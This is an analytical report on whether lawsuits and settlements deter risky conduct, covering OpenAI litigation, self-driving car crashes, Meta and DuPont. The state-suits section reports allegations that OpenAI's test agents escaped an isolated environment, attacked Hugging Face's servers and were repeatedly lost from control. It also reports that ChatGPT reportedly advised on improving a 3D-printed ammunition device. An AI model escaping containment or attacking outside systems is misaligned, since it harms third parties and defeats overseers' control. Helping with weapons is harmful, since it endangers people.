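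The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits say OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the shooter's conversations. OpenAI wants the cases heard in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are and where courts know the local law on guns, schools and mental health (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). In a copyright suit by Canadian news publishers, however, the company argued that a US court should hear the case. An Ontario appeal court rejected that argument in November (The Canadian Press, *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead*, 2026). Where a case is tried can greatly affect expected liability, since courts differ in what they award and how much a case costs to bring.

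British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the September suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, which he called inexcusable (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)).

OpenAI also fought to keep the shooter's chat logs secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December a federal judge ordered their release, except for narrow redactions and conversations about weapons and explosives. Mother Jones had already published some of the logs, including one in which ChatGPT reportedly praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and later advised her on improving it. So the suits are already harming OpenAI, before any court has decided whether it did anything wrong.

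### Suits by state governments

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). It also wants to hold Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally liable, so a judgment against him would affect someone who makes the company's decisions.

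Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states filed separately but share lawyers and large parts of the text. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of promising safety, especially to parents, while its products encouraged violence, suicide and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

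California's suit is entirely about such agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

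OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. Unlike compensatory damages, such an order depends on the company's gain. It could take away some of what a company gains by moving fast, but only gains that have become profit. If reckless testing helped a company raise money at a higher valuation while it was still losing money, it might have little to hand over.

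### What do the plaintiffs have to prove?

Many of the injury suits treat ChatGPT as a defective product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs in the suit over Adam Raine, who died at 16, argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. They also need the court to accept that software is a product, a question that is still unsettled.

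A product can also be defective because the seller failed to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. This theory gives a company less reason to delay a release, because the company can often add a warning and release on time. But a warning doesn't necessarily excuse a dangerous design.

Consumer protection law prohibits misleading customers. States like to use it because they can generally seek penalties without proving exactly how each customer was hurt. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026), so the maximum penalty would be $1 billion if a court counted 100,000 violations and $10 billion if it counted a million. But a company could avoid some of these claims by promising less, without making its products any safer.

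A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as a road or a river. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. This theory suits risks many people share, because a state can ask a court to stop the activity without waiting for each victim to sue. Applying the theory to AI testing is new, and a judge may decide that the legislature should deal with the problem.

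One possible defence is Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. In *Behind the Curtain*, the journalists VandeHei and Allen (2026) say the law probably won't protect chatbot companies, because the companies' own systems write the replies. A company could still argue that a user's prompts produced the harmful text, especially if the user had worked to get around its safeguards.

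Causation may be harder for the plaintiffs. Someone who died by suicide may have had other troubles, and the company can argue that the death would have happened anyway. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the traditional rule would require the plaintiffs to show that the police would more likely than not have prevented the shooting if OpenAI had called them. If the chance was only 40%, OpenAI would owe nothing on that claim, even if the court found that it should have called. The plaintiffs would have a stronger claim if they could show from the logs that ChatGPT itself helped with the attack.

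OpenAI can also argue that it had no duty to report, since American law doesn't usually require a company to protect strangers from someone else's crime. There are exceptions, and OpenAI was worried enough to ban the account, which may help the plaintiffs show that it could foresee the danger.

### How much could the pending claims cost?

A pending claim shows that somebody believes they were harmed, blames the company and has found a lawyer. These are some of the steps that determine *q*, the chance of having to pay. We don't yet know whether the plaintiff will win or how much a court would award. We also can't infer how many people were harmed from the number of suits, because some plaintiffs will turn out to be wrong about the cause and some families will never read the chat history that would have given them a claim.

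Still, a hypothetical example can give a rough sense of scale. Suppose OpenAI faces 60 injury suits, each with a 30% chance of costing it $20 million. Its expected liability would be $360 million, or about 0.03% of its $1.25 trillion valuation. If it lost all 60 and paid $100 million in each, the total would be $6 billion, or about 0.5%. If a month's delay reduced the company's value by 1%, the loss would be $12.5 billion, more than twice the $6 billion total.

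These figures may understate OpenAI's expected liability because they leave out the state suits and people who haven't sued yet. The claims are also likely to succeed or fail together. A ruling that ChatGPT is a defective product would strengthen dozens of claims and attract new ones, while a ruling that chatbots don't legally cause suicides could make most of the claims nearly worthless. A company deciding whether to release its next model has to consider both possibilities, but it should count only the liability that the new model would add, since delaying the release wouldn't spare it from paying for past injuries.

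Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is about 0.1% of the company's $1.5 trillion valuation in November 2026, and delaying a new model would not reduce it. The settlement matters to future decisions mainly as evidence of what a court might make the company pay next time.

### Did the claims change what companies do?

Character.AI made the clearest change to a product when, in October 2025, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Families had already sued, and the company may have wanted to limit what it would owe. The settlement can't have prompted the change, because it became public more than two months later.

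Axios links the ban to the suicides and to parents' testimony in Congress. These causes are hard to separate from the lawsuits, which also produce publicity. Tech Justice Law, which helped bring the first cases against Character.AI, credits them with raising public awareness and focusing the government's attention, though it has an interest in saying so. Without the suits, Congress might have heard less about the deaths.

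OpenAI also acted after a suit over a teenager's suicide. In September 2025, Bonta was "encouraged" by its steps and by a conversation with Altman, according to Bloomberg News' *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI was dealing with a grieving family, bad publicity and a regulator at once, so the suit may not have been what prompted the steps. Even if it was, OpenAI may have cared more about keeping Bonta from bringing another suit than about the damages it might owe the family. OpenAI also did not go as far as Character.AI, and the October 2026 complaints criticise it for rating its app as suitable for ages 12 or 13 and up.

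Private lawsuits had less to do with the changes after the Hugging Face attack. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents (Novak Jones, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models' Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies*). California did not sue until two months later, but a coalition of state attorneys general had already demanded more openness in August (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The coalition could investigate and sue, so the threat of legal action may have played a part. But OpenAI also had customers to reassure, and lawmakers were already discussing mandatory security audits.

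It would help to know whether similar companies that had not been sued made the same changes at the same time. If they did, regulation or publicity would be the better explanation. The destruction of Anthropic's pirated books is easier to attribute to the lawsuit, because the settlement required it. None of these changes involved holding back a new model. Character.AI restricted who could use an existing product, and OpenAI's framework covers what the company tells the public after something goes wrong.

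## Did lawsuits slow the makers of self-driving cars?

Companies were testing self-driving cars on public roads long before ChatGPT existed. Some of those cars have killed people, and the race to launch driverless taxis gave their makers reasons to hurry similar to those AI developers have now. Uber and Cruise each took their self-driving cars off the road after a serious crash and later left the business, but neither is known to have paid victims enough to explain that decision. Tesla kept expanding after losing a $243 million verdict, and Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, expanded too.

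| | Uber | Cruise | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Test car killed a pedestrian, March 2018 | Robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, October 2023 | Car on Autopilot killed one person and injured another, April 2019 | Two injury claims in 25.3 million driverless miles |
| Payment to victims | Undisclosed settlement | Reportedly $8–12 million | $243 million verdict, appealed; other settlements undisclosed | No public total |
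| Regulators | Arizona suspended testing | California suspended permits; about $2.1 million in penalties | Recall, federal defect investigation, dispute over the name "Autopilot" | Federal investigations, software recalls |
| Value | Unit worth $7.25 billion in 2019, about $4 billion when sold in 2020 | $30 billion in 2021; GM ended robotaxi funding in 2024 | About $1 trillion at the verdict, nearly $1.5 trillion five months later | $45 billion in 2024, $126 billion in early 2026 |
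| Changes | Second employee in each car, emergency braking left on | Software recall, new management, then closure | Product names, cameras on older cars | Software fixes |

### Uber stopped before it settled

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two employees in each car. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car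 while Uber's software was driving, and the employee was watching a television show on a phone.

Uber immediately halted testing in every city. Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test about a week later, and Herzberg's husband and daughter then settled with Uber for an undisclosed sum, less than two weeks after her death. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December, it again put two people in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

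The threat of a lawsuit may have contributed to the halt. A second death would have been hard to defend in court, and a jury might have added punitive damages. But Uber could also have lost its permission to test anywhere if someone else had died, and it would have wanted to find out what had gone wrong even if nobody could sue. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The only person a court punished was the employee, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment and had not helped decide to put one employee in each car.

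The unit was still worth billions of dollars after the crash. In April 2019, a year later, investors put $1 billion into it at a valuation of $7.25 billion. Uber transferred it to a rival, Aurora, in December 2020, in a deal that reportedly valued it at about $4 billion. Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora. By then the pandemic had cut demand for rides, and Uber was getting rid of businesses that lost money. Even a $20 million settlement with Herzberg's family would have been less than 0.3% of the 2019 valuation.

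### Was it the lawsuit or the lost permit that hurt Cruise?

In 2023, Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, was carrying paying passengers in San Francisco in cars without drivers. On 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision and pulled the robotaxi over, dragging her about 20 feet.

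California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that Cruise had left the dragging out of its account of the crash. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, Cruise had tried to show officials the full video, but the connection was poor and its staff did not point out the dragging. Within weeks, Cruise had stopped driverless operations nationwide, recalled 950 cars for a software fix and lost its chief executive. It cut about a quarter of its staff in December, and early in 2024 it lowered its own valuation of its shares by more than half.

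Fortune reported in May 2024 that the victim had received between $8 million and $12 million. Cruise also paid $112,500 to a California regulator, $1.5 million to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. In total, the crash cost Cruise at most about $14 million in known payments, while GM had spent more than $10 billion on the company. Cruise lost most of its value before the victim's settlement became public, and it would have been in nearly the same position if the settlement had cost nothing.

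The lost permit's role in closing the business is less clear. Cruise had resumed supervised testing in other states when GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable crash, so the cost of development can end a robotaxi business by itself. The suspension made that problem worse because Cruise spent more than a year without revenue from driverless rides while Waymo carried passengers in the city Cruise had left.

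The Cruise case shows that an accident can destroy far more value than the victim could ever claim, at least where a regulator can stop the business. It also shows how the fear of lawsuits can conflict with the need for a permit. A company worried only about lawsuits gains by revealing as little as possible, but one that needs a permit may lose everything if the regulator learns that it left something out.

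### The verdict against Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

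The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked a limit on which roads Autopilot would work on, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla had not given adequate warnings. In August 2025, the jury set compensatory damages at $129 million. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, $59 million of that was for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. The jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, so Tesla's share was $42.57 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

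Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Leaving aside legal fees and the effect on other cases, refusing made sense if Tesla thought its chance of losing $243 million was below about 25%. It had some reason for confidence because it had won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023.

Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla appealed in March. The appeals court has several options:

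| If the appeals court… | Tesla owes, before interest |
|---|---|
| upholds the whole award | $242.6 million |
| caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's part of the compensation | $170.3 million |
| makes punitive damages equal to Tesla's part | $85.1 million |
| decides that Tesla was not liable | Nothing |

Florida law limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages in many cases. Bloom compared the $200 million in punitive damages with the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which put the award well under the limit. Tesla's supporters say she should have used Tesla's share of the compensation, $42.57 million. Tesla also says an agreement the two sides made before the trial limits the total to $172 million, but the plaintiffs say the agreement refers to all of the compensation, not just Tesla's part (Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*).

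The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief for Tesla in July 2026. They asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the lower cap, arguing that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI the month before.

Business groups make the same argument in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). They say that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, that McGee was pressing the accelerator and had overridden the safety features, and that braking for objects outside the lane would make cars stop for hazards that weren't there. They argue that Tesla might have been safer from lawsuits if it had offered no driver assistance, so the verdict gives manufacturers a reason to leave out features that save lives.

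That last step depends on whether driver assistance saves lives. The groups cite NHTSA on its potential to do so, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, reported in 2024 that it had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Tesla could also have reduced its liability without removing Autopilot, such as by limiting it to highways or advertising it more modestly.

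The case for punitive damages is stronger if Tesla could have expected to avoid paying. Under Shavell's formula, $242.6 million is the right total for a $42.57 million harm if Tesla had about an 18% chance of having to pay. Nobody knows the actual chance, but the evidence in this case nearly stayed hidden. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after the company told the plaintiffs that crash data did not exist and an independent researcher recovered it. Without the data, the jury might have decided differently.

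On the other hand, companies can't plan around unpredictable penalties. In 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages against Tesla over another Autopilot death, although the business groups call the facts of the two cases nearly identical. That court stressed that Autopilot met industry standards and that Tesla had warned drivers against misusing it.

### Did the verdict slow Tesla down?

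Tesla had $44.74 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of March 2026, and its operations had brought in $3.94 billion over the previous three months (Tesla (2026)). At that rate, they would bring in enough to pay the whole judgment in less than six days. The company had set aside only an "immaterial" amount for the judgment. Tesla says it can't reasonably estimate what it might lose in other cases like this one, so any total for its pending claims would be a guess.

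Investors showed no clear sign of alarm. Tesla's shares fell about 1.8% on 1 August 2025, the day of the verdict, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 1.6% after a weak jobs report. The difference of 0.2 percentage points equals about $2 billion for a company worth roughly $1 trillion. It probably had nothing to do with the verdict, since Tesla's shares usually move more than the market. The shares rose about 2% on the next trading day, but Tesla had just announced a large share award for its chief executive, Elon Musk.

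This is a weak test, because the judgment was about 0.02% of Tesla's value, too little to detect in the share price. If investors had begun to expect hundreds of similar verdicts, the much larger loss might have been visible. Either they did not expect such losses, or the price already reflected the risk.

The roll-out did not slow either. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in June 2025, weeks before the trial. Active subscriptions to its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, rose from 0.95 million in mid-2025 to 1.28 million in March 2026, according to Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026). They rose in every quarter, though they might have grown faster without the verdict. Tesla began pilot production of the Cybercab, a car built to be a robotaxi, in early 2026, and a later company update lists it as in production.

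Tesla became less willing to face a jury. By July 2026, it had settled with the daughter of Johna Story, 71, the first pedestrian known to have died in a crash linked to Tesla's automation (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026). By early September, it had also settled with the family of Genesis Mendoza Martinez, who died when his Model S hit a parked fire truck at about 70 mph. Tesla had blamed him for ignoring warnings in the manual and in the car (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*). *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the judge had called the name "Autopilot" plausibly misleading and allowed claims over Musk's public statements to proceed, so a jury would have heard both issues.

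Both amounts are secret. The Benavides verdict probably raised them, since a family's lawyer could point to $243 million. But a company that can pay every family quietly may treat the payments as a running cost.

Regulators have had a more visible effect on the product than lawsuits have. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state over the name "Autopilot", and Tesla stopped using the name in its marketing there within about two months. NHTSA is also investigating whether Full Self-Driving can fail to detect when glare, dust or fog obscures its cameras' view. It opened that investigation after the crash that killed Story, and Tesla executives said in April 2026 that the company had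 changed cameras on older vehicles to address the problem.

Customers who brought a class action over Tesla's claims about its technology asked a judge to stop the company from selling Full Self-Driving while the case continued. The judge refused in September 2023 and sent four of the five plaintiffs to private arbitration, leaving one to pursue the case in court.

In one pending case, unlike the injury suits, damages could grow with Tesla's valuation. Shareholders sued three days after the verdict, alleging that Tesla had misled them about Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and its robotaxis. Tesla has asked the court to dismiss the suit. Damages in such cases depend on how much investors overpaid. If misleading claims accounted for 1% of a $1 trillion valuation, investors who bought all of Tesla's shares at that price would have overpaid by $10 billion. Actual damages would be much lower because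 most shareholders did not buy during the period in question.

A company can also reduce its expected liability by getting the law changed. Florida Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee on 13 March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again. According to Electrek, disclosure records show that a lobbying firm recently began representing Tesla on this kind of liability.

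### Waymo and the cost of waiting

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and more than 400,000 by February 2026. Throughout this growth, it could be held liable for any injury its cars caused, with no driver to take two-thirds of the blame.

*Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared liability insurance claims from 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with claims against human drivers. The human data came from the insurer Swiss Re, covered more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles, and was adjusted to match the places where Waymo operated.

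| | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage claims | 9 | 78 | 88% fewer |
| Bodily injury claims | 2 | 26 | 92% fewer |

Against newer cars, which have more safety features, Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

The researchers worked for Swiss Re and Waymo, and Waymo has an interest in the result. Liability claims are still a useful measure, because claimants have every reason to report harm even if the company would prefer they didn't. Two injury claims is a small number, and both were still open. But even if Waymo was lucky and would normally have had about seven over that distance, that would be 73% fewer than human drivers. The study can't tell us much about deaths, because American drivers kill roughly one person per 80 million miles and the study covered only 25.3 million.

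If these results hold, delaying Waymo's cars would lead to more injuries. Suppose fear of lawsuits kept the cars off the road for 10 million miles that people then drove themselves. By the study's figures, those miles would lead to about ten injury claims instead of one. Waymo's expected liability includes the one claim its cars would cause, but it isn't reduced for the nine they would prevent, because courts don't pay companies for preventing accidents. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation estimated that allowing self-driving cars once they are slightly safer than people, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of American lives over several decades.

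Liability doesn't always put the safer product at a disadvantage, though, because a robotaxi company competes with taxis and private cars whose drivers can also be sued. With 2 injury claims where human drivers would have 26, Waymo would pay less for injuries than they do unless each claim cost it more than 13 times as much. Its claims could cost that much more because a human driver may have little to pay with. California requires insurance of only $30,000 for one injured person, although many drivers carry more, while Cruise reportedly paid at least $8 million for one severe injury. Holding rich companies fully responsible while most drivers pay little could therefore discourage the safer choice. Waymo's growth suggests that this has not yet slowed it much.

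### What carries over to AI models?

The Benavides verdict is the closest precedent for a chatbot or an AI agent, because the jury found the user mostly to blame but still held Tesla responsible for a third of the compensation. The jury heard about both Autopilot's design and how Tesla described it. A developer that encourages people to trust a model with medical questions or unsupervised work may face the same argument, though it may also be able to shift most of the compensation to the user, as Tesla did.

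But crashes are unusually easy to sue over. Someone is hurt at a known time and place, the police write a report, and the car records what it was doing. A person who gets bad advice from a chatbot may never realise that it was wrong. Chat logs may also be harder to obtain. The researcher in the Benavides case worked from data the car had recorded, but developers keep chat logs on their own servers, and it took a court order to release most of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations.

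A faulty robotaxi also injures only the people near it, and a company can launch in one city, count the injuries and fix the software before it moves to the next. An AI developer can limit early access to a model too, but a general release may reach hundreds of millions of people within days. They use it for so many purposes that a fault may show up in only a few of them.

Nearly every state requires drivers to carry insurance, so insurers have records of how often human drivers injure people per million miles, and researchers could compare Waymo against those records. No comparable record exists of the harm done by human advisers, friends or search engines per million conversations. That makes it hard for a court to decide whether a chatbot is unreasonably dangerous, or for a developer to prove that its product makes people safer.

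California stopped Cruise by withdrawing the permission it needed to run driverless cars there. The state did this 22 days after the crash, long before a jury could have heard the case. American developers don't need a permit to release a chatbot, so a state that wants to stop a developer generally has to persuade a judge, as California is now trying to do over OpenAI's agent testing.

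## Have very large settlements changed how companies behave?

Billion-dollar settlements have made companies change particular products and procedures, usually because the agreement required it. It is harder to tell whether the prospect of such a settlement makes companies more careful beforehand. The best evidence comes from older industries, where economists have studied what companies did when their liability rose or fell. The companies did respond, but partly by finding ways to avoid paying. Some hid what they knew, some left dangerous work to smaller firms, and some abandoned a market.

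### Facebook's $5 billion penalty

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, concluded that Facebook had broken a privacy order it accepted in 2012. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, nearly 20 times the previous record for a privacy penalty (Morris, 2019, *Facebook to Pay $5 Billion Penalty for Privacy Violations*). But Facebook had taken in nearly $56 billion the year before (MPR News, 2019), so the penalty was about a month's revenue.

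On 12 July, when news broke that the FTC had approved the deal, Facebook's shares rose about 1.8%, while the S&P 500 rose about 0.5%. For a company worth roughly $580 billion, the difference is more than $7 billion, which exceeds the penalty. Shareholders had already borne most of the penalty's cost through the share price, because Facebook had told them in April to expect to pay between $3 billion and $5 billion. The news also removed the risk of a worse outcome, as some experts had thought the FTC might fine Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, or seriously limit his authority.

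The scandal itself did more damage, at least for a while. Facebook's shares fell nearly 7% on the first trading day after the reports, a loss of about $36 billion, and took about two months to recover. As with Cruise, investors seem to have feared lost customers and tighter rules more than any payment.

The FTC order constrained Facebook's decisions more than the $5 billion payment for past conduct did. Facebook had to reorganise its oversight of privacy from the board down. Zuckerberg has to certify personally that the company is complying, and a false certification could expose him to civil or criminal penalties. This puts some of the risk on a decision-maker, whereas the company's shareholders paid the $5 billion. Facebook also has to review the privacy risks of each new or modified product before releasing it, which can delay a launch.

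How well the order worked is disputed. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had not fully complied, and Meta denied it.

### Meta's settlement over teenagers

Meta reached its next record settlement on 26 August 2026, agreeing to pay about $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, according to the Associated Press (2026). The states accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive for children. The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) explains that they also alleged Meta misled the public about the risks and collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, News From The States reports.

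Meta may end up paying much less than $17 billion. It owes the states $12.19 billion over 10 years, and the total rises to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). Scientific American gives slightly higher figures, $12.7 billion and a further $5.3 billion, which add up to the $18 billion in many headlines. If Meta pays the $12.7 billion in ten equal year-end payments, the settlement costs it about $7.8 billion in today's money at a 10% discount rate. Each payment would equal about two days of its 2025 revenue, which was roughly $200 billion.

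The states had sought around $200 billion in damages. Even $18 billion is only 9% of that, so a company that saw a 10% chance of losing the whole amount would have expected to lose less by settling. Meta settled in the second week of the trial. The jury had heard from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, but not yet from Zuckerberg, whom the states' lawyers expected to call.

Meta says the settlement will give teenagers a default two-hour daily limit on Instagram and Facebook, and that most of the terms will last 10 years. The California Attorney General says the apps will also block overnight use unless a parent lifts the block. Meta will hide the number of likes on posts by default, and an independent auditor will check that it complies. The terms still needed court approval when the parties announced them. The terms could cost Meta more than the payments, because they reduce the time teenagers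 spend looking at its advertisements.

The Journal reports that the states will receive the extra $5.3 billion from Meta only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and together pay the same amount. Meta has publicly urged both to join, arguing that teenagers who face restrictions on one app move to another. Taken at face value, this means Meta would pay $5.3 billion more to have its rivals restricted too. But it may expect them to refuse, in which case it would not have to pay the extra money. Ordinary damages have no such condition, so a careful company can still lose customers to a careless one.

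The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers. The states sued in 2023 and settled in 2026, and the payments will continue until about 2036. The settlement therefore came at least five years after the conduct, and Meta's annual revenue grew by about 70% between 2021 and 2025.

Any change in Meta's share price on the day of the settlement would be a poor measure of what the deal cost the company, because it would combine investors' relief that Meta had escaped a $200 billion claim with their concern about the limits on teenagers' use. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) reports that thousands of similar suits by individuals and school districts continue, so the price would also reflect what investors thought the deal meant for those suits.

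### What did DuPont expect to pay?

To judge whether the threat of liability failed, we need to know what executives expected to pay when they made the decision. Companies rarely reveal this, but lawsuits forced the chemical company DuPont to hand over thousands of internal documents. Shapira and Zingales (2026) used them in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* to reconstruct a decision DuPont made in May 1984.

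DuPont made Teflon with PFOA, a chemical that does not break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. Its plant in West Virginia released PFOA into the air, the Ohio River and landfills. By the early 1960s, the company's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1981, DuPont monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA while pregnant. Two of the babies had birth defects in their eyes and nostrils. DuPont moved its female workers out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the people who lived nearby. In 1984, DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from the area and found PFOA in it.

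The heads of nine DuPont business units met to discuss whether to stop using PFOA, build an incinerator to limit the pollution, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop. They carried on, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales estimate what the options were worth in 1984:

| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profits from continuing to use PFOA | About $1.1 billion |
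| Harm to the health of 70,000 people near the plant | At least $369 million |
| Cost of building and running the incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Legal payments DuPont eventually made | About $100 million |

The estimate of harm covers six diseases and leaves out damage to the environment. Even so, it is about 20 times the cost of the incinerator, so society would have gained a great deal if DuPont had built one.

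DuPont eventually paid a little over $1.1 billion, mostly in two settlements, in 2005 and 2017. Shapira and Zingales discount these payments at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on US Treasury bills in 1984, which reduces them to about $100 million. Spending $18.8 million on the incinerator to avoid a $100 million loss made financial sense for DuPont only if the chance of the loss was above about 19%. If DuPont had expected to pay the same number of dollars immediately, a 2% chance would have been enough. Because of the delay, the loss had to be about ten times as likely to deter DuPont.

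Was the chance really below 19%? Shapira and Zingales argue that it took four unlikely events to make DuPont pay so much:

- The victims found a lawyer, Robert Bilott, who normally defended chemical companies and knew what to look for in their records.
- DuPont's staff had written frankly in emails without realising that the other side could obtain them.
- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a toxic substance to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
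- Bilott's team spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, which linked PFOA to disease.

If each event had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was 6.25%. That figure understates DuPont's chance of being caught, because a whistleblower, a regulator or a different lawyer might also have exposed it. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let companies report chemical risks late without full penalties. They sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. Evidently many companies had withheld reports without being caught.

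The 19% threshold also depends on interest rates, which were high in 1984. At a 5% rate, the payments would have been worth about $300 million, and the incinerator would have made sense at a chance of less than 10%. But Shapira and Zingales assume that the incinerator would have spared DuPont all of the payments. If it had spared only half, the threshold would have been about 38%.

The threat of having to pay $100 million, however likely, would not have persuaded DuPont to give up $1.1 billion in profits. Liability might have persuaded it to build the incinerator, but not to stop using PFOA.

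The executives may not have thought they were choosing to harm anyone. According to the memo from the 1984 meeting, they agreed that long-term exposure to low doses of PFOA was not a health hazard. But insiders called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", and DuPont avoided learning more. In 1991, its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". A company lawyer ran workshops on what not to write down. Recipients of one 1994 memo had to return their numbered copies for shredding.

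Such secrecy lowers *q*, the chance of having to pay, and delays any payment. Shapira and Zingales conclude that higher penalties might give companies even more reason to hide information. They found that by the time news of the pollution appeared, the executives involved had died, retired or kept their reputations.

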